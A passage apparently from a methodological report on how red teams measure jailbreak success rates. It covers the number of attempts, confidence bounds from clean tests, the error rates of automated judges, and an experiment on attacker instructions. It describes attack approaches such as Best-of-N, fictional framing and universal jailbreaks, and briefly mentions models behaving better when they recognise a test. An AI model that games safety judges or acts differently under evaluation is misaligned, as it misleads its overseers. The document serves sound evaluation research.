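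The shop's threat model describes a customer who keeps trying for an hour, so ten attempts is realistic and the relevant figure is the true success rate over ten attempts, which is 40%. One team's 78% is an inaccurate estimate of that rate. The other team's 6% is fairly accurate but measures a different rate, so the shop shouldn't rely on it when deciding to launch.

This explanation assumes that attempts are independent and that all goals are equally hard. Attempts are not independent if the attacker learns from each reply. Goals are rarely equally hard, and this matters a great deal. Suppose five of the shop's 100 goals succeed every time and the other 95 never do. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, and the first team would still expect to report 6.4%. But ten attempts now reach no more goals than one does, so the true rate stays at 5% instead of rising to 40%. The shop would be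 much better off, because it would have five specific weaknesses to fix. If the judges' errors remain independent, however, the measured rates for ten attempts would be 22% and 67%, and most of the "successes" would be false alarms.

Real targets usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng and colleagues represent the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Each goal's chance of success per attempt is a draw from that curve. After a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

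ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. A small α means that many goals are nearly impossible, so the rate climbs slowly. By fitting the curve to 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04. This would save a team a lot of computing, but the curve describes the judge's verdicts, including its false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of a perfectly safe target's responses, independently each time, the method will correctly predict that the measured rate approaches 100%.

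The shop also can't be sure this is what happened. A perfect judge and a true rate of 6% per attempt would produce much the same figures if the second team had made about 25 attempts per goal. In that case, nearly all of the 78% would be real successes. To tell these explanations apart, the shop needs the number of attempts and a human check of both judges' verdicts.

### What a test without failures shows

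Suppose the shop's developers patch the assistant, and it then has no failures when tested once on each of the 100 goals. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this chance the probability of false certification and calculates how many trials are needed to keep it below 5%. At a harm rate of 1%, it takes 299 clean, independent trials, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95% and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 5%. Rarer harms require proportionally more trials, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. The 5% is the chance that a system this unsafe would pass. The chance that a system that passed is this unsafe is different, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be unsafe before the test.

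When a test of n inputs finds no failures, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% for the shop's 100 goals and 0.57% for the 520 prompts in the widely used AdvBench set. Kaur recommends publishing this limit instead of just stating that testers found no harmful responses. The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test, so an assistant that resists 520 English requests may still fail in Italian.

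Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company, and such companies have an interest in how customers value different kinds of tests. The arithmetic is still correct, and Kaur acknowledges that it is elementary and rests on assumed harm rates. However, one of the paper's more striking claims needs a qualification. Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, and gives the example of a 520-prompt test comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, where the clean result is 1.4 times as informative. But the less safe system would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safer one two or three times, so a single failure also points towards the safer system, only less strongly than a clean result does. Kaur notes this later in the paper, but the headline claim is easy to misread.

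The trials also have to be independent, but test prompts often aren't, because many are variations on a few patterns. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 that a harm rate of 1% requires. When an attacker adapts, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply.

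Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 illustrates the confusion over units. It reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal in four of 328 cases. The cases were prompts, and Anthropic had sampled five responses to each, or 1,640 in all. As Kaur points out, users receive individual responses, and readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

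If the judge misses one failure in ten, the team needs 332 trials instead of 299. Even a perfectly safe assistant would almost never get a clean result over 299 trials if the judge wrongly flagged 2% of its responses. Someone therefore has to read the flagged responses before the team can say whether the result was clean.

Comparing two systems takes far more trials than setting a limit on one. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has only 2,100 items. Fewer trials are needed at higher rates. By the same formula, the shop would need about 155 goals per version to detect a drop from 20% to 10%.

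### Attacks that also succeed against safe systems

A high success rate seems to show that an attack method is a good test. Kaur explains why it may show nothing. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a test procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the probability that it reports one in an acceptably safe system. If the procedure finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

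(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

If a procedure reports a failure with probability *q*₁ = 0.9 for unsafe systems and *q*₀ = 0.1 for safe ones, a single campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If both probabilities are 0.9, neither finding a failure nor finding nothing changes the odds, because each result is equally likely for safe and unsafe systems. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.85, five independent campaigns that find nothing provide less evidence of safety than one such campaign with *q*₀ = 0.1. All three procedures have the same success rate against unsafe systems, so that rate alone can't distinguish them.

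A procedure can "succeed" against a safe system because the request is harmless, like the questions about dating apps in the set by Chu and colleagues, or because the judge raises false alarms. In the shop's case, ten attempts with the worse judge flag 78% of goals for the leaky assistant and 65% for one that never leaks, so each flagged goal raises the odds that an assistant is leaky by a factor of only 1.2. A single attempt with the better judge flags 6.4% of goals for the leaky assistant and 2% for the other, but each flagged goal raises those odds by a factor of 3.2.

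To estimate *q*₁, Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptably safe.

The shop can build these controls more easily than an AI laboratory can. The positive control could be a copy of the assistant that hands over any address on request, and the safe system could be a copy with no access to the order database. The second copy can't leak a real address, so any leak the judge reports is a false alarm. However, the judge may err at different rates on the real assistant than on these copies. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, and the positive control would then make the test look more sensitive than it is.

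### Variation between goals and between runs

If two assistants both have an attack success rate of 20% on 100 goals, it matters whether the attacks succeed on the same goals every time. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) describes a way to find out. It first distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

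For a red team, the first quantity is the rate on the goals it happened to write and the second is the rate on the whole population of goals in the threat model. Their margins of error differ. Suppose a team runs *n* goals *K* times each. Let *B* be the variance of the success chance from goal to goal, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same goal. Then

variance of the measured rate = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*).

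The first term reflects the choice of goals and drops out if the team cares only about the goals it has. Repeating the test shrinks only the second term.

If an assistant always fails on the same 20 goals, *B* is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and *W* is zero. As an estimate for the wider population, its rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Repeating the test does not reduce this, so the team has to write more goals. If the assistant instead has a 20% chance of failing on each goal, *B* is zero and *W* is 0.16, and ten runs cut the standard deviation from 4 points to 1.3 for both quantities.

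Real systems have both kinds of variation, and Keller and colleagues separate them with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds of success on a question equal the model's overall level plus a term for that question's difficulty. The software estimates how much difficulty varies between questions and attributes the remaining variation to the runs. The researchers tried this on 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks.

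In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent for any one question but varied more between questions, a difference the average alone doesn't show.

The distinction can also change the outcome of a comparison. Two models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark, yet the evidence may be too weak to say which is better at questions of that kind. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*, a common shortcut, gives a margin of error that is valid for the wider population but too large for the fixed benchmark. Mixed models often give narrower margins for the wider population than simpler methods, but they need more assumptions, some of which NIST says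 evaluators can check.

None of the three benchmarks involves an attacker, so the method's value for red teaming is still an inference. The method also can't make up for a bad judge. If a judge always mistakes a certain kind of refusal for a success, goals that draw that refusal will look easier than they are.

### Findings that need no rate

Red teamers who only want to find new failures don't need comparable rates, as Chouldechova and colleagues accept. A single finding can also be strong statistical evidence. If a procedure has a 1% chance of reporting a leak from an assistant that can't leak, then by Kaur's reasoning one reproduced leak multiplies the odds that the assistant can leak by about 100. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a system with a rare failure can still pass almost every test.

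Such red teams still need to define success and avoid reading a trend into their findings. If the shop's testers found 12 problems in spring and 5 in autumn, the assistant may have improved, or the autumn team may have had less time.

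## How responses are scored and how often judges err

In the kitchen shop's hypothetical example, one team's judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses and the other's flagged 10%. Real judges have similar error rates, and sometimes much higher ones. Some also miss most successful attacks, which makes a weak assistant look safe. Error rates depend on the judge's design and the responses it reads.

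### Five kinds of judge

The simplest judges check for fixed text. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, explains that early studies often counted an attack as successful if the response didn't begin with a phrase from a list of refusals. A second team can reproduce these verdicts with only the list and the matching rule. But the verdicts are often wrong, because a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still contain nothing useful. Keyword rules work better when there is a fact to check. The shop's team could search responses for the addresses in its order database, so that invented ones no longer count. Another team would need the same copy of the database to reproduce the results.

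A trained classifier learns to sort responses by studying labelled examples. HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark from 2024, uses one built from Meta's Llama 2 13B. It reads a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, then predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. To reproduce its verdicts, another team needs the same weights, input template, threshold for a "yes" and cutoff point for long responses. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), the judges read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so harmful text after that point couldn't affect their verdicts. Gao also compressed the HarmBench classifier to run on one small graphics card, and it still gave its original verdict on 98.7% of responses.

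A general language model can act as a judge if it gets a rubric, a written set of scoring instructions. With some rubrics, the judge gives one overall verdict. With others, it scores parts of the decision separately. In JADES, for example, the judge splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each and adds up the results. To repeat the scoring, a second team needs the exact rubric, including any examples, the model version, the temperature, the number of calls per response and the rule for turning the model's reply into a verdict. That last rule can matter a great deal because some replies are malformed. When Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, malformed replies left them with only 245 usable test items out of 300. Judges can also refuse to assess harmful text, so Mu used a model with its safety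 restrictions removed.

A panel combines several judges, as in the AILuminate benchmark, so its results depend on each judge's settings and on the voting rule. Alotaibi and colleagues report both majority and unanimous verdicts from their three models, but they didn't test whether the panel does better than one well-instructed model. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI uses one model, GPT-5.4-mini, in three roles. As Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the model separately rates whether a response complies, whether it addresses the attacker's goal and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. The response counts as a success only if all three ratings reach their cut-offs.

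Human judges are the usual standard for checking other kinds of judges. Although a team can't replicate another team's judges, it can give its own the same guidelines, training examples and entry test, and withhold the same information from them. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), outside labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before labelling.

### Scores and cut-offs

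A yes-or-no verdict is easy to count, but it doesn't distinguish a vague hint from a complete set of instructions. Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT in 2024 to deal with "empty" jailbreaks, where the model stops refusing but says little of use. Its judge gives refusals a zero and rates other responses on how convincing and how specific they are. These ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1.

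Calculating an attack success rate from graded scores requires a cut-off. Schwinn and colleagues used five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted level 3 and above as successes, including partial answers with heavy caveats. A ten-point rubric works the same way but has more possible cut-offs. On scales from 0 to 1, JADES has a published cut-off of 0.25, while Timm and colleagues require 0.75 for compliance and relevance and 0.5 for content. Half an answer would generally count as a success under JADES and a failure on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

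The scales also differ in what they measure. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to rate the model's willingness to comply, so malicious code that doesn't run could still count as harmful. StrongREJECT is meant to measure how useful the answer is, so a model that complies but writes nonsense gets a low harm score.

None of these scales accounts for who is asking. In November 2026, Scale AI, a data company that sells red-teaming services, published a scoring scheme for cyber misuse tests that does. Graders give each conversation two scores (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, 2026). "Request posture" describes what the user asked for. Graders set it before they see the response, because a dangerous answer can make an ordinary question look malicious. "Capability uplift" describes how much closer the response brought the user to causing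 harm, measured by what the user would still have to supply. Together, the two scores determine whether a finding is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium).

In invented conversation A, a user wants to check their own code for weaknesses, and the model writes a polished, well-documented scanner. In invented conversation B, a user names a company they want to break into, and the model writes a scanner that works but is clumsy and full of disclaimers. On five-point scales, a judge might rate A's answer 5 for how convincing it is and 5 for how specific it is, and B's answer 3 and 4. The usefulness score below is the average of an answer's two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

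| Scheme | Response A | Response B | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | success | success | neither |
| Usefulness, 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.63 | A |
| Ten-point rubric, cut-off at 8 | 10, success | 7, failure | A |
| Scale AI's two scores | P2 | P0 | B |

The last row follows an example from Oathout and colleagues, who rate the same working scanner as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. The ranking reverses because scoring by usefulness means treating every request as harmful. That is reasonable for a fixed list of harmful requests but not for a security tool, where most people asking are defenders. However, a second team using Scale's scheme has to match two ratings and the table that combines them. It also can't average the results without deciding how many medium findings equal a critical one.

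Scale's published comparison of models uses a simpler rule. In September 2026, the company sent 1,849 prompts to six models, and a language model marked a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, which has open weights, produced violations on 44% of prompts, and the two best closed models on under 1%. Because each response was marked only as a violation or not, these rates don't show how many findings would be critical.

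### How often judges agree with people

Mu compared six automated judges on the same human-labelled responses. The five that need a general language model were all given the same one, so differences between those five reflect their design. On a set of 400 responses, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. StrongREJECT agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%.

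A second set, of 330 responses, contained no refusals and only 73 successful attacks, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but 35% of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses, of which 55 were real successes, and missed another 18. Its attack success rate would be 26%, when the true rate was 22%. The two rates are fairly close because the misses offset many of the false alarms. The errors would matter much more to a developer who used the individual verdicts to decide what to fix.

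JADES ranked highest on both sets. Its creators assembled the first set, which could have favoured JADES, but the second came from the makers of a rival judge.

Gao found much larger differences when comparing the HarmBench classifier with three small language models on 596 responses. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority vote determined its label. The last column below is calculated from Gao's other results.

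| Judge | Flagged responses that were real successes | Real successes that it flagged | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

When the small models flagged a response, they were usually right, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the real successes. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because the responses come from HarmBench's own validation set for it. Gao also didn't try to improve the language models' instructions, and a better rubric might have helped them.

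*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) offers a likely reason why small models miss so much. Eight judges sorted the same 900 responses into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share they classed as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 responses from a different target, Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance, while Claude Opus 5 found 179 cases. Llama still agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of those responses, because most were refusals. Labelling every response a refusal would have produced about 72% agreement.

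The small judges mostly labelled compliant responses as evasion. The rubric described evasion as drifting into fiction, role-play or educational overviews without harmful detail, and many attacks ask for the harmful answer in those forms. In the first set, the reference judge found 26 successes among attacks that used a fictional frame. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognised none, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recognised all 26. Bin Safi didn't test a yes-or-no rubric, which would show whether the evasion category caused these errors. The reference judge isn't fully accurate either. On samples that people also labelled, it found compliance in 15–17% of responses, while the human labels suggested 27–28%.

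Without the three smallest judges, the highest compliance rate was still about twice the lowest on the first set and 2.7 times the lowest on the second. Choosing a capable judge therefore removes the worst errors but doesn't make two teams' rates interchangeable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) similarly found that verdicts from different language-model judges were only moderately correlated.

### The same judge on different responses

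Schwinn and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy on ordinary test data poorly predicts its accuracy on responses from attacked models, which can be garbled or oddly phrased. They collected 6,642 human labels for the output of five attack methods on four models and compared them with the verdicts of four judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. For unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

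The "coin flip" in their title describes accuracy on doubtful cases, because people labelled only responses that a trained version of StrongREJECT had already flagged. The sample therefore contains few of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, and the result is compatible with Mu's figure of around 90% for more typical responses. Accuracy varies even on doubtful cases. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used deliberately hard examples, and its researchers agreed with their judge on 91% of 80 verdicts about whether a response was unsafe and 79% of 104 verdicts about whether a model had refused a harmless request.

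Schwinn and colleagues count 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but give the shares as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts are more plausible, because the researchers also say that responses became rarer as the harm rating rose. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged were false alarms. Many came from Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, each of which the judge could misclassify. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

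FAR.AI's judge is more likely to miss a successful attack than to count a failed one as a success. Timm and colleagues checked it against 600 human labels and found 89.0% agreement. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed 33% of successful biology attacks and 11.4% of successful cyber attacks. These figures may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the team re-examined only the cases where judge and human disagreed, which can raise agreement but not lower it.

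The judge's misses matter because the leaderboard counts "universal" jailbreaks, which must succeed on more than 75% of the goals in a domain. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every attack, an attack that worked on 95% of goals would score about 73% and not qualify. In biology, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%. The judge probably misses fewer of the detailed answers that the best attacks produce, since the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cyber security.

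There is less evidence on how judges perform across languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of 3,150 responses in ten languages. In English, GPT-4o called nine responses unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 called eight. In Swahili, they called 129 and 133 unsafe, and 94 and 71 "invalid". By GPT-4o's verdicts, the Swahili attack success rate is 41% if invalid responses count as failed attacks and 59% if they are excluded. The paper also compares GPT-4o with people on 300 responses and calls them closely consistent, since people found 136 unsafe and GPT-4o found 150. Those totals imply at least 14 disagreements, but there could be many more if disagreements in opposite directions cancelled out.

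Response length may matter too. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that success rates in the HarmBench paper were lower when the target could write longer responses. They suggest that the judge's error rate may change with length, but this is an inference from the success rates, and nobody in that comparison measured the errors directly. Until someone does, teams comparing results should at least use the same length limit.

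### When only the wording changes

A judge's verdict can change even when the substance of a response stays the same. Bin Safi cites work by Eiras and colleagues (2025) in which safety judges missed up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful responses when only the style changed. Attackers can also learn to produce responses that the judge scores as successful even though they don't achieve the goal, or harmful responses that the judge fails to flag.

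The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Weng and colleagues asked judges whether AI agents had broken a written safety policy, then reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had to agree kept its meaning. The researchers also ran the original instructions three times to measure how much verdicts varied when the wording stayed the same. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts differed between identical runs 6.8% of the time, so most of its apparent sensitivity to wording was noise. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the original did. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

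Substantive changes to the policy had a much larger effect. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. Two teams that use the same word for their criterion but set different thresholds could therefore get very different rates of unsafe verdicts from the same model and responses.

A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra sensitivity to equivalent rewrites. Weng and colleagues still call it "fragile" and give it 0.54 out of 1 on their overall reliability score. The whole deduction comes from the share of its changed verdicts that involved clear-cut cases and equivalent policies. That share isn't corrected for noise, so the judge loses points for changes that might have happened on a plain rerun. The separate results are more informative than the overall score.

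People also adjust a rubric after they start labelling. In Bin Safi's study, some target models answered a request for help with stealing card data by explaining how to protect it. Counting these replies as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. After two more decisions of this kind, the share had risen from 42.3% to 58.7%, while compliance stayed at about 22%. A team that counts every non-refusal as a success would have reported a much higher success rate from the same responses.

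By contrast, rerunning the same judge on the same responses can change individual verdicts while barely changing the overall rate. Bin Safi's reference judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 12.1% of the first 900 responses over three runs, yet the compliance rate stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. A second team could therefore reproduce the rate but not the list of successful attacks.

### How far people agree with each other

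Judges' measured error rates are accurate only if the human labels are right. In the Anthropic study, which left "harmful" undefined, agreement between raters was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher in later studies with detailed guidelines. Two annotators on Timm and colleagues' team reached 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters. Bin Safi's annotators reached 0.80 and 0.70 on two samples of about 40 responses each. The three labellers for Mu's first data set reached 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.

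Such disagreement limits how accurate any judge can appear. Suppose two people agree on 85% of yes-or-no labels and make independent mistakes at the same rate. Each is then wrong about 8% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with either of them on only about 92% of responses. A judge that agreed with one of them more often than that would probably have learned that person's mistakes. Using the majority vote of several people as the label raises this limit.

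This calculation assumes that every response has a correct label, which may not be true for contested harms. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against reading much into a judge's accuracy on matters such as stereotyping or hate speech unless the team has first defined them. The benchmark that Weng and colleagues used gives each response both a strict and a lenient human label. The two labels differ for about 10% of responses, and for those the correct verdict depends on which policy the team has adopted.

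Experts can disagree even about the attack goals. Two specialists rated each of FAR.AI's 180 technical goals for feasibility and harm. They largely agreed on most goals, but less so on those involving chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with legitimate industrial and safety work. For such goals, a team could report results under both a strict and a lenient reading instead of a single rate.

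### Calibrating and correcting a judge

The most direct remedy is a shared set of human-labelled responses. Each team runs its judge on the set before the test and publishes the true and false positive rates. The sets used by Mu and Gao could serve this purpose for English. Schwinn and colleagues have released 971 difficult responses that at most one of their four judges got right. They also released an easier set of 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy on these requests is 70%, but it would probably be lower on new responses because the researchers chose the requests by accuracy on the same data. A team that tested only those requests would also leave out the harms that are hardest to recognise.

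A team can use a shared set to check whether two judges differ, but to learn how either performs on a new target, it needs labelled responses from that target, and 100 harmless ones may be too few. If the shop's judge wrongly flags two of 100 harmless responses, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. If the measured success rate is 6.4% and the judge catches 90% of real leaks, the corrected success rate could then be between zero and about 7%. If the judge instead wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 harmless responses, the range for the corrected rate narrows to roughly 4–6%.

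A small audit is even less informative about a judge's misses when the model rarely complies, because the sample contains too few successful attacks to show what share the judge overlooks. This limits the audit by Timm and colleagues, who checked 100 random responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely complied.

Once a judge's error rates are known, correcting the measured success rate can help, depending on the method. Gao suggests multiplying that rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers a rate that was already far too low, because precision doesn't account for successes the judge misses.

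Precision also changes with the target. On a model with a true success rate of 5%, the HarmBench classifier would report about 20% if it kept the same true and false positive rates. Multiplying that by the old precision would still give 17%. The correction based on true and false positive rates avoids this problem, but it fails if those rates differ between targets. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, reports that its judge made 43 false alarms and three misses in 500 responses. It concludes that the judge, if anything, understates the defence's benefit. That follows only if the judge makes errors at similar rates with and without the defence.

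In theory, a panel of judges can outperform a single judge. Suppose three judges each catch 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flag 10% of failed ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote catches 97% and wrongly flags 3%. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms but catches only 73% of successful attacks. FAR.AI makes the same trade-off with its three cut-offs.

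Real judges, however, often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. If errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed the same, but it fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on these responses. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so agreement within a panel isn't evidence of accuracy. A panel is more useful for showing disagreement. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human labels and found that LlamaGuard agreed with people more often overall but flagged many harmless answers, while a GPT model raised fewer false alarms. Publishing both judges' rates would at least show readers how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

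Bin Safi proposes publishing how many responses the judge put in each category, a check that needs no human labels. If the judge labels 180 of 900 responses as evasions and none as compliance, someone should probably read the evasions. Bin Safi also proposes publishing the exact rubric and reporting the compliance rate alongside the non-refusal rate.

People should read the responses behind any finding that could delay a launch. If the shop's judge flags 64 of 1,000 responses, someone can check all 64 against the order database in an afternoon. That removes the false alarms but finds none of the missed leaks, so the reader also needs to check a random sample of the responses the judge passed. If a sample of 200 contains no leaks, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1.5% of the passed responses contain one.

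Scoring responses for technical harm requires expertise in the subject. FAR.AI's labellers were experts in red teaming but not in chemistry or biology, so they checked whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, not whether it was correct. For coding agents, Oathout and colleagues recommend that cyber experts decide whether what the agent built is dangerous.

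## Experiments that change one part of the test

The kitchen shop's two teams used different judges and made different numbers of attempts, so their reports alone can't show which difference mattered more. To find out, the shop could rerun the second team's test with the first team's judge and change nothing else. Any change in the rate beyond the usual variation between runs would come from the judge. Comparing published studies rarely answers such questions, because most differ in many parts at once.

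These experiments are therefore the strongest evidence on which parts teams have to standardise. If changing a part moves the success rate by 30 points, teams have to agree on that part before they compare results, but each team can handle it in its own way if the rate barely moves. The size of an effect can also depend on the rest of the test. For example, the shop's worse judge distorted the rate far more with ten attempts per goal than with one.

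### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues (2026) experimented with the instructions that tell attackers what to look for. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 were automated. They found 13 dimensions on which the instructions differ.

| Dimension | Range in practice | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the named risk | any harmful behaviour, or one field such as medicine | varied |
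| Length | one line to several hundred words | measured |
| Examples | none, or complete worked attacks | measured |
| Definitions of harm | none, or criteria for each category | measured |
| Attackers' expertise | crowdworkers to licensed professionals | fixed |
| Target and access | a chat window, or direct access for software | target varied |
| Rules of conduct | forbidden actions, or orders to ignore ethics | copied from the template |
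| Role | attacking only, or also judging and reporting | fixed |
| Evaluation | a yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a score during the attack | fixed |
| Format of the findings | free text or a set form | fixed |
| Time and resources | 30 minutes to two weeks, with or without a cap on queries | fixed |
| Timing | everyone together, or each attacker alone | fixed |
| Incentives | pay, prizes or appeals to AI safety | not applicable |

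Human and automated exercises differ on some of these dimensions. Instructions for human testers often forbid certain actions, such as deleting data, while instructions for attacker models often tell them to ignore ethical limits. Pay for human testers ranges from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by a security professional.

### 45 sets of instructions

The researchers took five real templates, all written for people, from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each template for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of breadth, producing 45 sets of instructions. The broadest version named only the kind of harm, the intermediate one named a narrower harm within it, and the most specific one added an example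 request.

A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then generated 100 attack prompts from each set, and a standard automated method refined them. The 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models produced 20,812 valid results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Named risk: broad, intermediate, specific | 0.183, 0.161, 0.173 |
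| Length: short, medium, long | 0.180, 0.149, 0.192 |
| Examples: with, without | 0.217, 0.144 |
| Definitions of harm: with, without | 0.151, 0.187 |

All four differences were statistically significant. For autonomy and physical harm, the rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. The rate rebounded only for psychological harm, from 0.160 to 0.227, and this raised the average after its dip at intermediate breadth.

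Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacking model free to use what it already knows, and long ones give it material to build on. Medium-length instructions may restrict it without helping. Similarly, an example gives the model a pattern to copy, while a definition may set a limit that leads to refusals. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

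The researchers also compared how much the instructions and the target model affected the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). A typical shift (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds by 1.31 for the target model, 1.24 for the kind of harm and 1.16 for the template. From a starting success rate of 17%, these shifts would raise the rate to about 21%, 20% and 19%. They conclude that the kind of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target. The figure for templates is probably too low, because the analysis had already attributed some of the differences between templates to examples and definitions.

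### What five templates can show

Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute templates contain examples, and only the Meta and AI Security Institute templates define harm. The measured effect of examples is therefore a difference between two templates and the other three, and any other feature that sets those two apart could have caused it. Length also depends partly on the template. The institute's is by far the longest at 373 words, while KAIST's has 73. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is observational. A cleaner test would delete the examples from one template and change nothing else.

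The researchers assigned breadth deliberately, but they changed the harm along with it. Under autonomy, the narrower harm was copyright infringement, and the specific example was a request for a long passage from a novel. The fall from 0.192 to 0.153 may just mean that the target models are fairly resistant to reproducing text from novels. Each kind of harm had only one specific example, so the finding about specific instructions depends on three requests.

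The attacking model also wrote its own goals from the instructions, so instructions that steered it towards milder goals could produce a higher success rate without exposing worse behaviour. By Chouldechova and colleagues' standard, the rates may not estimate the same quantity. This supports the researchers' broader argument that instructions determine which harms a test covers, but it weakens the case for treating a higher rate as a sign of a better test.

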